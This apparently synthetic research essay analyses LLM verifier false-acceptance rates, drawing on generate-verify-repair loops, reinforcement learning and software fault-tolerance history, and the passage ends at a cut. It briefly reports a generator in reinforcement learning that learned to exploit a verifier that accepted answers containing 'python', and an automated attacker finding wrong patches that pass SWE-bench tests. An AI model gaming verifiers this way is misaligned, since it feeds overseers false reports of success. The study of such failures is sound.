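# Verifier error rates: fixed properties or properties of generator-verifier pairs?

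## What a false-acceptance rate is and where the disagreement begins

In a generate-verify-repair loop, an AI model (the generator) produces an answer, a second model or a program (the verifier) accepts or rejects it without knowing the true answer, and a repair step rewrites rejected answers until one passes. Developers use such loops for mathematics, programming and the operation of software tools, where a single answer from a language model is often wrong. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is usually the worse error, because acceptance ends the loop and the mistake reaches the user. The false-acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

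Anyone deciding how far to trust a loop needs to know the verifier's false-acceptance rate. Published values are easy to find, but researchers disagree about what they describe. The rate might be a fixed property of the verifier, which an engineer could look up once and use everywhere. It might hold only for the generator whose mistakes the verifier was judging. Or it might be an average over individual wrong answers, some of which the verifier accepts nearly always and others almost never.

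### One loop, step by step

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces a single word problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, first gave the correct answer: 150 minutes make 15 ten-minute billing intervals, for a total of 75 dollars. The same model, acting as verifier, judged this answer eight times and accepted it four times, short of a majority, so the answer went to repair. Wu and colleagues had sabotaged the repair step by giving it a copy of the problem with 17 minutes in place of ten. The repaired answer, 40 dollars, was wrong, but the verifier, which still had the original problem, accepted it six times out of eight, and the loop returned it.

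Because of the sabotage, the case can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen, but it does include both verifier errors in one run. Its repair step can be described by two rates. The repair rate *r* is the chance that a repair turns a wrong output correct, and the damage rate *d* is the chance that it turns a correct output wrong. Wu and colleagues measured *r* = 0.32 and *d* = 0.79 with the sabotage, and *r* = 0.42 and *d* = 0.02 for the same model without it.

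Researchers can tell that 75 is right and 40 is wrong because they have an oracle outside the loop, a costly or hidden source of truth against which they score the verdicts afterwards. For GSM8K the oracle is an answer key, and for programs it can be a set of unit tests that the verifier has no access to. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, warn that "a verifier is not an oracle". Oracles can also be wrong. In one case they report, 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it failed. If a verifier accepts one of those answers, the scorer records a false acceptance even though the verifier was right. The designer of the oracle also has to decide whether a correct answer with faulty reasoning counts as correct, and *f* depends on that decision.

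### The arithmetic of acceptance

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs and the oracle marks 600 of them correct. The base accuracy *p*, meaning accuracy before any checking, is 0.6. The verifier accepts 540 of the 600 correct outputs, so its true-acceptance rate *s* is 0.9 and its false-rejection rate, 1 − *s*, is 0.1. It also accepts 120 of the 400 wrong outputs, so its false-acceptance rate *f* is 0.3. Many authors call *f* the false-positive rate, and some give only its complement, 1 − *f*, as the true-negative rate.

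| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The user sees only the 660 accepted outputs. Precision is the share of them that are correct, here 540/660, or 81.8%. In general:

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* and *s* held where they are, precision depends heavily on *f*:

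| *f* | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision | *J* = *s* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 93.1% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 81.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 240 | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 60.0% | 0 |

The last column is discrimination, *J*, also called Youden's index. It is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When *J* = 0, the verdict carries no information about correctness, and precision is the same 60% that the generator achieves alone.

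The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 − precision, is easily confused with *f*, but it depends on the generator even if *f* does not. If *s* stays at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, switching to a generator whose base accuracy is 0.9 raises precision from 81.8% to 96.4%, because the same verifier has fewer wrong outputs to let through. Nobody disputes this effect; the disagreement is about whether *f* itself also changes with the generator.

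Precision is the key figure because, if a generator keeps making fresh attempts until the verifier accepts one, the probability that the accepted answer is correct equals the precision in the long run. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and tests all 144 pairings of 12 models with up to ten attempts per problem. Precision minus base accuracy predicted the improvement well, and did so better at ten attempts than at three. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues, for programs checked by unit tests, that resampling cannot lower the probability of a false positive and so cannot raise accuracy past a ceiling, whatever the computing budget. A loop that repairs an old answer is more complicated because its results also depend on *r* and *d*, but it too stops when the verifier accepts an answer,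 and that acceptance may be false.

Measured values of *f* cover most of the range in the table and extend beyond it. Gupta and Joshi list 2.0% for one model that scores mathematics answers, and 33.6% for a language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six vision-language models check their own answers to questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Across the eight settings of Wu and colleagues, *f* ranges from 10.9% to 87.5%. This spread alone does not settle whether the rate is a property of the verifier or of the generator-verifier pair, because the verifier, generator and task all change from one figure to the next. In six of Wu's eight settings, the verifier and the generator are also the same model.

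### An average over the errors in the test

The disagreement is clearer for a single output. The output-level acceptance probability, *a*, is the fraction of trials in which a verifier accepts one answer when asked about it many times, with some randomness in how it generates its verdicts. The verifier accepted the wrong answer of 40 dollars in six of eight trials, for an estimated *a* of 0.75, while the average over all wrong answers in the same setting was 0.36. It accepted the correct answer of 75 dollars in four of eight trials, against an average of 0.82 for correct answers. Eight trials give only a rough estimate, but both answers are far from their averages.

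If a test contains *n* wrong outputs, the false-acceptance rate that it measures is, apart from sampling noise, the mean of their acceptance probabilities:

*f* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

The disagreement begins because *f* depends on the generator's mix of errors as well as on the verifier. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrong outputs in the example contain a plain slip, which the verifier accepts with probability 0.1, and 100 contain a subtle mistake, which it accepts with probability 0.9. Then *f* = (30 + 90)/400 = 0.3. If another generator also gets 400 of 1,000 wrong, but with 100 plain slips and 300 subtle mistakes, the same verifier has *f* = (10 + 270)/400 = 0.7, and precision drops from 81.8% to 65.9%.

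The rate would not have changed if every wrong output had the same *a*, because the mix of wrong outputs would not have mattered. Gupta and Joshi, who take the distinction from Egashira and colleagues, call a verifier's errors random when they depend only on whether the output is correct, and systematic when they depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A false-acceptance rate measured on one generator applies to others if the errors are random, but may not if they are systematic.

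### Whose rate is it?

Suppose an engineer has only the published entry for the language-model judge on MATH-500, which gives a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%, so *s* = 0.838. She wants to use this judge with a new generator whose base accuracy on her problems is 0.6. She needs to know whether to trust the 78.9% precision that the formula gives.

She should if the rate belongs to the verifier alone. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical theory of how unreliable problem-solvers combine into reliable ones, gives each verifier two constants, which correspond to *s* and *f*. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *s*/*f*, regardless of where the answer came from. Here the odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and multiplying by a ratio of about 2.5 gives roughly 3.7 to 1, the same 78.9%. On this view the engineer needs to measure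 only her generator's base accuracy. This works because Aksu's result assumes that, given whether an answer is correct, the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's.

If the rate belongs to the generator-verifier pair, the engineer's figure applies to somebody else's generator. Lu and colleagues define the false-positive rate as a function of the solver, the verifier and the dataset, though they also say it describes "the verifier in isolation", which shows how easily the two views can be confused. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers, and their results show how large the error can be. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta (*f* = 0.32), but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (*f* = 0.83). The comparison used only problems on which every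 generator had produced at least one wrong answer, so the gap does not come from the generators failing on different problems. Suppose the engineer's new generator has a base accuracy of 0.8 and the verifier has *s* = 0.9. If she assumes *f* = 0.32 but the true value is 0.83, she will expect a precision of 91.8% and get 81.3%, hardly more than the 80% she would get with no verifier. An engineer who takes the pair view therefore measures *f* again on wrong answers from her own generator, using an oracle to identify them.

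Under the pair view, the relationship between the two models also matters. In self-verification, a model checks its own output. In same-family verification it checks a different model from its own family, and in cross-family verification it checks a model from another family. A model family is a group of models from one developer with a shared lineage, such as Qwen2.5 in its several sizes, but studies define its boundaries differently. Lu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and even separate a base model from versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Zhou and colleagues group Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 together. So when Qwen2.5-72B judges Qwen3-32B, Lu and colleagues would call it cross-family verification, while Zhou and colleagues would call it same-family. This inconsistency makes it harder to attribute the 0.83 to a shared family, as does the fact that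 Qwen3-32B is much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator's strength. They explain that weak generators contradict themselves and make other surface errors that a verifier can spot, while strong ones follow an early mistake through consistently.

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) treats the acceptance probability *a* as a property of each wrong answer, which varies across the generator's errors. He argues that the average alone does not determine what happens when a loop checks more than once. Suppose two verifiers each have *f* = 0.3 on the same 400 wrong answers, so 120 pass the first check. If one verifier accepts every wrong answer with probability 0.3, a second independent check cuts the 120 to 36. If the other accepts the same 120 every time, a second check removes none of them. Those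 120 are a blind spot, a kind of error that the verifier always or nearly always accepts. An average measured on her own generator is enough for an engineer who runs a single check, but if she repeats the check she also needs to know how *a* is distributed, which requires running the verifier on the same wrong answers at least twice. Han supports the argument with proofs and simulated data, but has not yet reported measurements from a real generator and verifier.

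All of these positions are compatible with *f* as the mean of *a*, but they differ over how much of *a*'s variation an engineer can safely ignore. Aksu ignores all of it. The pair view keeps the differences between different generators' errors, and Han also keeps the differences within a single generator's errors. Which simplification is safe is an empirical question, and the answer could easily be different for a unit test and for a language model.

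Even a rate from the right pair may go out of date while the loop runs. The wrong outputs in the second round are largely rewrites of answers that the verifier has already rejected, often made using its objections. They are a different population from the first drafts, so the verifier may wrongly accept them at a higher or lower rate. Wu and colleagues treat the rates as stable only over a short stretch of rounds and call this a local approximation. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which the verifier's verdict and explanation went back to the generator. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that began wrong ended both wrong and accepted, and cumulative false acceptance grew by 9 to 15 percentage points on average. A cumulative count can grow while the rate per turn stays constant, so this is weaker evidence of a shifting *f* than it looks. Gupta and Joshi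 raise the same worry about training, where the generator itself changes, and note that almost all the rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs. The engineer therefore needs to score a separate sample of wrong answers from the later rounds, because any rule for when to stop repairing that relies on her first-round figure will be off by however much the rate has changed.

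## The case that the rate is the verifier's own

Treating *f* and *s* as constants of the verifier saves a lot of measuring. The 12 models that Lu and colleagues tested would need 12 pairs of numbers instead of 144, and an engineer could apply them to a new generator on the day it comes out. Each rate also takes only a few hundred outputs to estimate. If the verifier accepts 30% of 400 wrong outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

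The view requires only that the rates stay steady enough to lead to the right decisions over the period, and across the generators, for which someone uses the rates. Many decisions need only these two rates and the generator's base accuracy.

### Decisions that need only two rates

One such decision is which verifier to use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers scientific problems for which a language model screens candidate solutions and human experts read whatever passes. It caps the false-rejection rate, so that few valid solutions are lost, and picks the verifier under that cap that rejects the most wrong solutions. An expert reads 1/precision candidates for each valid one, or 1 + (1 − *p*)*f*/(*ps*). If 2% of candidates are valid and *s* = 0.95, the expert reads about 16 candidates per valid solution when *f* = 0.3 and about six when *f* = 0.1. However,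 the paper defines both rates over a particular distribution of problems and solutions, so a different source of candidates could change them.

The two constants go further in reinforcement learning, where developers use the verifier's verdicts to train the generator. In a common method, the generator writes a group of answers to each problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training step makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer earns *s* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the gap between them is *J*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, *w*, then changes over time:

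d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from *J* is positive while the generator still produces both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction of change. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is zero. A small positive *J* slows learning, but in theory wrong answers still die out. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the rewards at random. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

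This is an impressive result for such a simple model, but the experimenters made the errors random themselves. Gupta and Joshi point out that even then, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same *J*. With *J* = 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections did, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Systematic errors can be far worse. In another experiment they describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the generator learned to exploit this, ending with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. It would have been hard to predict this from the verifier's average error rate at the start of training.

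### The Odds Law

If a verifier accepts correct outputs with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*, whichever generator wrote them, then one acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *s*/*f*. This rule leads to an especially strong result for loops that check an answer several times.

Now add a second check, and assume that, once we know whether an output is correct, the first verdict tells us nothing more about the second. The odds grow by the same factor again. Aksu calls the single step the verification odds law, and by repetition *k* independent checks give:

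odds after *k* checks = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*s*/*f*)ᵏ

Take a generator that is right half the time (*p* = 0.5) and a verifier that never rejects a correct output (*s* = 1) but accepts 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3). The odds start at 1, and each check multiplies them by 3.33. Out of 1,000 outputs, the 500 correct ones all survive, while the wrong ones dwindle:

| Checks passed | Wrong outputs left | Odds of correctness | Precision |
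|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 3.3 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 11.1 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 37.0 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 123 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 412 | 99.8% |

An output that is as likely to be right as wrong is almost certainly right if it passes five checks by a mediocre verifier. Each check reduces the wrong outputs by a constant factor, so each further tenfold cut in the error takes about two more checks. The example comes from Han, who uses it to show how much of this gain disappears when verdicts are correlated.

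Setting *s* = 1 ignores the chance that the verifier rejects a correct output, which arises at every check. In Aksu's example, with *p* = 0.55, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, five checks bring precision to 99.9%, but only a third of the correct outputs pass all five, and the generator needs between five and six fresh attempts on average. That is still only a few dozen model calls. He estimates that majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many attempts, would need about 1,400 samples to reach the same precision.

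The law has a threshold at *s*/*f* = 1. Above it, enough independent checks can raise precision to any level short of 100%. At exactly 1, where *J* = 0, precision stays at *p* however many checks the engineer adds. Below 1, the verifier accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones, so reversing its verdicts makes it useful. For example, reversing the verdicts of a verifier with *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.6 gives *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.4.

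Away from the threshold, *s*/*f* and *J* can rank verifiers very differently. For example, a verifier with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6 and one with *s* = 0.31 and *f* = 0.01 both have *J* = 0.3. With a base accuracy of 0.6, the first has a precision of 69% and the second 98%, but the second needs about five attempts per accepted answer, while the first needs one or two. So no single summary of a verifier is best, and a published *J* without *s* and *f* leaves out what most users of a loop need.

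In *Maestro Order*, a companion paper on software that chooses how many checks to run, Aksu (2026) reports agreement with the formula to within 0.004, but in a simulation that drew each verdict from fixed values of *s* and *f*. The result confirms that the software follows the formula but can't test whether a deployed verifier has fixed rates, as Aksu makes clear. His design sensibly treats both rates as provisional. It keeps re-estimating them as true answers become known, and it relies less on any verifier whose ratio drifts towards 1.

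### Nineteen models on the same test cases

Giving each verifier its own error rate is useful only if verifiers differ, and they differ a great deal. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 222 tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated environment or repairing code. For each task, the model had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects invalid ones. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on hidden cases, 4,993 in all, 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong. Every model's programs were tested on the same wrong solutions, so the mix of errors can't explain the differences between models.

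The models' programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. Crashes and timeouts earned no credit, so a missing rejection wasn't always an acceptance. The rejection figures therefore put only an upper limit on *f*, and a lower limit on *J* and *s*/*f*. Five of the models show the range:

| Model that wrote the verifiers | *s* | *f* (at most) | *J* (at least) | *s*/*f* (at least) |
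|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 5.4% | 0.62 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 16.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 3.7% | 0.53 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 20.8% | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 10.5% | 0.11 | 2.0 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-terra tie on *J*, but an engineer who cares about the precision of accepted answers should strongly prefer GPT-5.6-terra. Two numbers per model are enough to show this, as we would expect if error rates belong to the verifier.

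A model's average rates also combine very different programs. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every case of their task. An *s* of 0.6 therefore mostly means that some programs worked and others rejected everything, not that each correct solution had a 60% chance of passing. The programs that rejected everything also accepted no wrong solutions, so they lowered the model's average *f* without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. How often programs accept wrong solutions also depends on the kind of error. GPT-6-astra's programs accepted 7.4% of deliberate attempts to fool them but at most 5.4% of all wrong solutions, so they must have accepted ordinary mistakes less often.

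The rate also depends on the harness, the software that manages the model's calls and tools. The main comparison ran every model in the same harness. When Yin and colleagues moved Qwen3.7 Plus to a different one, its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 57.6% to 34.0% and its rejection of wrong ones rose from 82.6% to 92.1%. Someone who holds that the rate is the verifier's own can accept this by counting the harness as part of the verifier. The published rate then applies only to that combination of model and harness, and an engineer who changes the harness has to measure again.

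Gupta and Joshi found equally large differences in their survey. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. Two of these configurations came from the same library but disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Language-model judges varied as much when researchers gave them worthless responses, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and GPT-o1 6.0%. The choice of verifier clearly has a large effect on the error rate, whatever part the generator plays.

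### Checkers that follow a fixed rule

The view looks strongest when the verifier is an ordinary program. A unit test suite runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. In both cases, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the writing style is familiar, and the same output always gets the same verdict unless the test environment is unstable.

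Some checks have an error rate of their own. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, look for checks whose chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, however the claim was produced. One example is Freivalds' test, which checks a claim that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If the claim is false, the two sides agree with probability at most one half. Using five independent random vectors lowers that to at most 1 in 32. The limit holds for every wrong *C*, including one from an adversary who knows the test but not the random vectors.

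A random spot check works the same way. If a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates at least one, checking a requirement at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/20. A schedule with ten violations is much easier to catch than one with a single violation, so the acceptance probability *a* still varies between wrong outputs. But it can never exceed 0.95, and this limit follows from the task, without any measurements on a generator. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with model-based checkers, which can fail systematically even when their average performance is good. They would admit such a checker to their protocol only if its false-acceptance probability had an upper limit that held for every strategy for producing claims.

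Aksu makes a similar argument for proof checkers and type systems, whose false acceptance "is bounded by soundness" regardless of who wrote the proof. This is correct about the formal statement, but Lean doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including vacuous statements that are trivial to prove. They also cite a system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, with a precision of only 84.5%. The proof checker's own *f* may therefore be practically zero while the *f* of the whole procedure, judged against the intended problem, is not.

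Unit tests have a more basic problem, because they examine only some of a program's behaviour. A deterministic test suite either accepts a given wrong output every time or rejects it every time, so *a* is always 1 or 0. Its false-acceptance rate is therefore the share of the generator's wrong outputs that pass every test. That share depends on which errors the generator makes, even though the tests are fixed.

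A mathematics checker in the survey by Gupta and Joshi accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Suppose that this is its only fault, and that two generators each give 400 wrong answers. If four of the first generator's errors are off by one on a large number, *f* = 1%. If the second generator often miscounts and makes 60 such errors, *f* = 15% for the same checker.

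Real test suites have gaps like this. When Yin and colleagues examined the official checkers for their tasks, they threw out all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 35 of them because the checker counted skipped tests as passed. A generator whose wrong solutions never cause a test to be skipped would not benefit from this fault. The amount of searching also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks in one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. These percentages are shares of tasks, not values of *f*, but the tests were the same in both cases.

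A verifier's gaps don't always get worse with use. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. False acceptance did not grow over 800 training steps. The generator apparently never learned to exploit the gaps, so an engineer could have kept using the rate measured at the start of that experiment. When the tests are fixed and the generator isn't searching for their weak points, there is a decent argument for treating *f* as constant.

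### What has to stay constant

For a single check, the view holds only if the verifier accepts every wrong output with the same probability *a* or the mix of errors stays fixed. The first condition fails for any deterministic checker that accepts some wrong outputs and rejects others. The second is more realistic, but it depends on the generator and the task, so an engineer can't confirm it by inspecting the verifier.

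Repeated checks also need independent verdicts, which a stable mix of errors does not guarantee. If the verifier in the worked example is a deterministic test suite, every rerun accepts the same 150 wrong outputs, and precision stays at 76.9%. Asking a language model to reread its evidence can cause a milder form of the same problem. Aksu proves that no series of verifiers working from the same evidence can decide more reliably than the best possible use of that evidence, and he lists independence among his idealised assumptions. Freivalds' test gets independent verdicts by using fresh random vectors. For two language models, or one model asked twice, multiplying by *s*/*f* a second time requires first showing that the verdicts are independent.

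## The case that the rate belongs to the pair

Many language-model verifiers judge an answer by what they learned in training, without running tests or proving anything. Suppose a generator gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training data often repeated the mistake. A verifier trained on much the same data probably learned the same wrong year and accepts the answer. It might easily catch other wrong years, but this generator rarely produces them. A generator's errors cluster where its knowledge is weak, and if the verifier's knowledge is weak in the same places, it mostly receives the errors it is worst at catching.

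Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least on questions about science, social science and everyday facts, where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. In Sudoku, by contrast, anyone who knows the rules can check a completed grid, even if they can't solve the puzzle.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share a wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against the 33% that random choice would give. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so:

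*f* = P(judge errs | generator errs) × P(same wrong option | both err)

Suppose the judge errs on 20% of all questions. If its errors are independent of the generator's, *f* is 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%. A judge with the same overall accuracy could instead err on half of the questions the generator gets wrong and pick the generator's wrong option in 60% of those cases, which would make *f* 30%. Most verifiers see the proposed answer and reason about it, so they may do better than this simple judge, but the same problem arises when they have to rely on memorized facts. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors against true answers separately for each model it judges.

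### The covariance formula

To see how much this matters, consider a problem *x* drawn at random from those that a loop will face. Let *g*(*x*) be the chance that the generator errs on it, and *v*(*x*) the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer to it. The generator errs and the verifier accepts with probability *g*(*x*)*v*(*x*). Averaging over problems gives E[*gv*], and dividing by the generator's overall error rate, E[*g*], gives the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts:

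*f* = E[*gv*] / E[*g*]

The covariance of *g* and *v* is E[*gv*] − E[*g*]E[*v*], so we can rewrite this as:

*f* = E[*v*] + Cov(*g*, *v*) / E[*g*]

E[*v*] depends only on the verifier and the problems, but the second term also depends on the generator. It is positive if the verifier tends to be lenient on the problems that the generator gets wrong, and negative if it tends to be strict there. It is zero if *g* or *v* is the same for every problem, or if the two are uncorrelated.

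Suppose half the problems are algebra and half are counting problems. The verifier can substitute a proposed solution back into an equation, so it accepts only 10% of wrong algebra answers, but it accepts 70% of wrong answers to counting problems. E[*v*] is therefore 0.4. Here are three generators that all have a base accuracy of 80%, with the verifier accepting 90% of correct answers in each case:

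| Generator's error rate (algebra / counting) | Wrong answers per 1,000 problems | Accepted wrong answers | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% / 35% | 200 | 125 | 62.5% | 85.2% |
| 35% / 5% | 200 | 35 | 17.5% | 95.4% |

For the generator that errs mostly on counting, the covariance is 0.045. Dividing this by 0.2 gives 0.225, which raises *f* by 22.5 percentage points. For the generator that errs mostly on algebra, the covariance is −0.045, so *f* falls by the same amount. An engineer who knew only the generators' accuracy would have no reason to expect a difference.

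The value of *f* depends on how a generator's errors are distributed across problems, not on how many there are. If the generator halves its error rate on every problem, Cov(*g*, *v*) and E[*g*] both halve, and *f* stays the same. But if the first-row generator's error rate falls to 5% on algebra and rises to 30% on counting, its overall error rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, while the number of accepted wrong answers rises from 80 to about 108.

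The true-acceptance rate *s* can also vary with the generator. If *u*(*x*) is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, the same derivation gives *s* = E[*u*] − Cov(*g*, *u*)/(1 − E[*g*]). For example, Kim and colleagues studied judges that used their own answers as the key. Each judge rejected every correct answer to a question it got wrong, so it underrated models more accurate than itself.

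All of this is simplified, because *v*(*x*) does not depend on which wrong answer the generator gave. On the same problem, a miscount that is off by one has the same acceptance probability as a miscount that is off by a thousand. In reality, two generators that fail on exactly the same problems could still have different false-acceptance rates if they give different wrong answers.

### Coincident failures in software

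The reasoning behind the formula comes from a dispute over safety-critical software. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that independent work is not enough to justify this calculation. They imagined drawing each program at random from all those that programmers might write, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of these that fail on input *x*. Two separately drawn programs both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Over random inputs, this gives:

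P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely. One program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time, but the actual figure is 0.37%. If one program has failed, there is therefore a 64% chance that the other has failed too.

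Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop with different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*ᴬ] E[*θ*ᴮ] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ)

Dividing by E[*θ*ᴬ] gives the chance that B fails when A has failed. If A is the generator and B fails by accepting a wrong answer, this is the formula for *f* above. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, because problems that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

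Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had already tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But 1,255 tests made at least two programs fail, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

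The published counts also show what would happen if one of these programs served as a verifier. Suppose program 3 recomputes each answer and accepts it if the two results match. It can then accept a wrong answer only on a test where it fails as well:

| Program being checked | Its failures | Failures shared with program 3 | *f* (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97 | 94 | 97% |
| 20 | 936 | 325 | 35% |
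| 22 | 9,656 | 52 | 0.5% |
| 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |

These are upper limits, since two programs can fail on the same test with different results. The 97 failures of program 25 also came from only three faults. Even so, it would be hard to name a single false-acceptance rate for program 3, because it is nearly useless as a check on program 25 in the worst case but catches every observed failure of program 24.

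Program 3 came from the University of Virginia and the other four from the University of California at Irvine, so shared coursework can't explain the overlap. In several cases the programmers had the same misunderstanding. Four of the 27 assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. More than one missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. This is close to the pair view's assumption about language models, though it also shows that authors don't need a common origin to have the same gap.

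Engineers were slower to apply the lesson to checkers. A checker usually does something simpler than the program it monitors, so it seemed reasonable to expect different mistakes. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that this doesn't remove the problem. They measure coverage, the share of a program's failures that the checker detects (1 − *f*), and call it "a characteristic of the checker and the particular primary", where the primary is the monitored program. Their model also tracks which wrong output the program produces, so it avoids the simplification in *v*(*x*).

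They warn about a mistake that is also easy to make with a verifier. Suppose an engineer measures a false-acceptance rate of 10% on algebra and 70% on counting, and the two types of problem are equally common. If she weights the rates by how common the types are, she gets E[*v*] = 40% for every generator. To get *f*, she has to weight them by how many wrong answers her generator gives on each type. Without knowing the sign of the covariance, she can't tell whether 40% is too high or too low.

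### Spectrum effects in medical tests

Medicine has had a similar argument about diagnostic tests. If we treat a wrong answer as the disease, a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) corresponds to 1 − *f*, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) to *s*. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, traces both terms to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy, who introduced them as measures of a test's efficiency.

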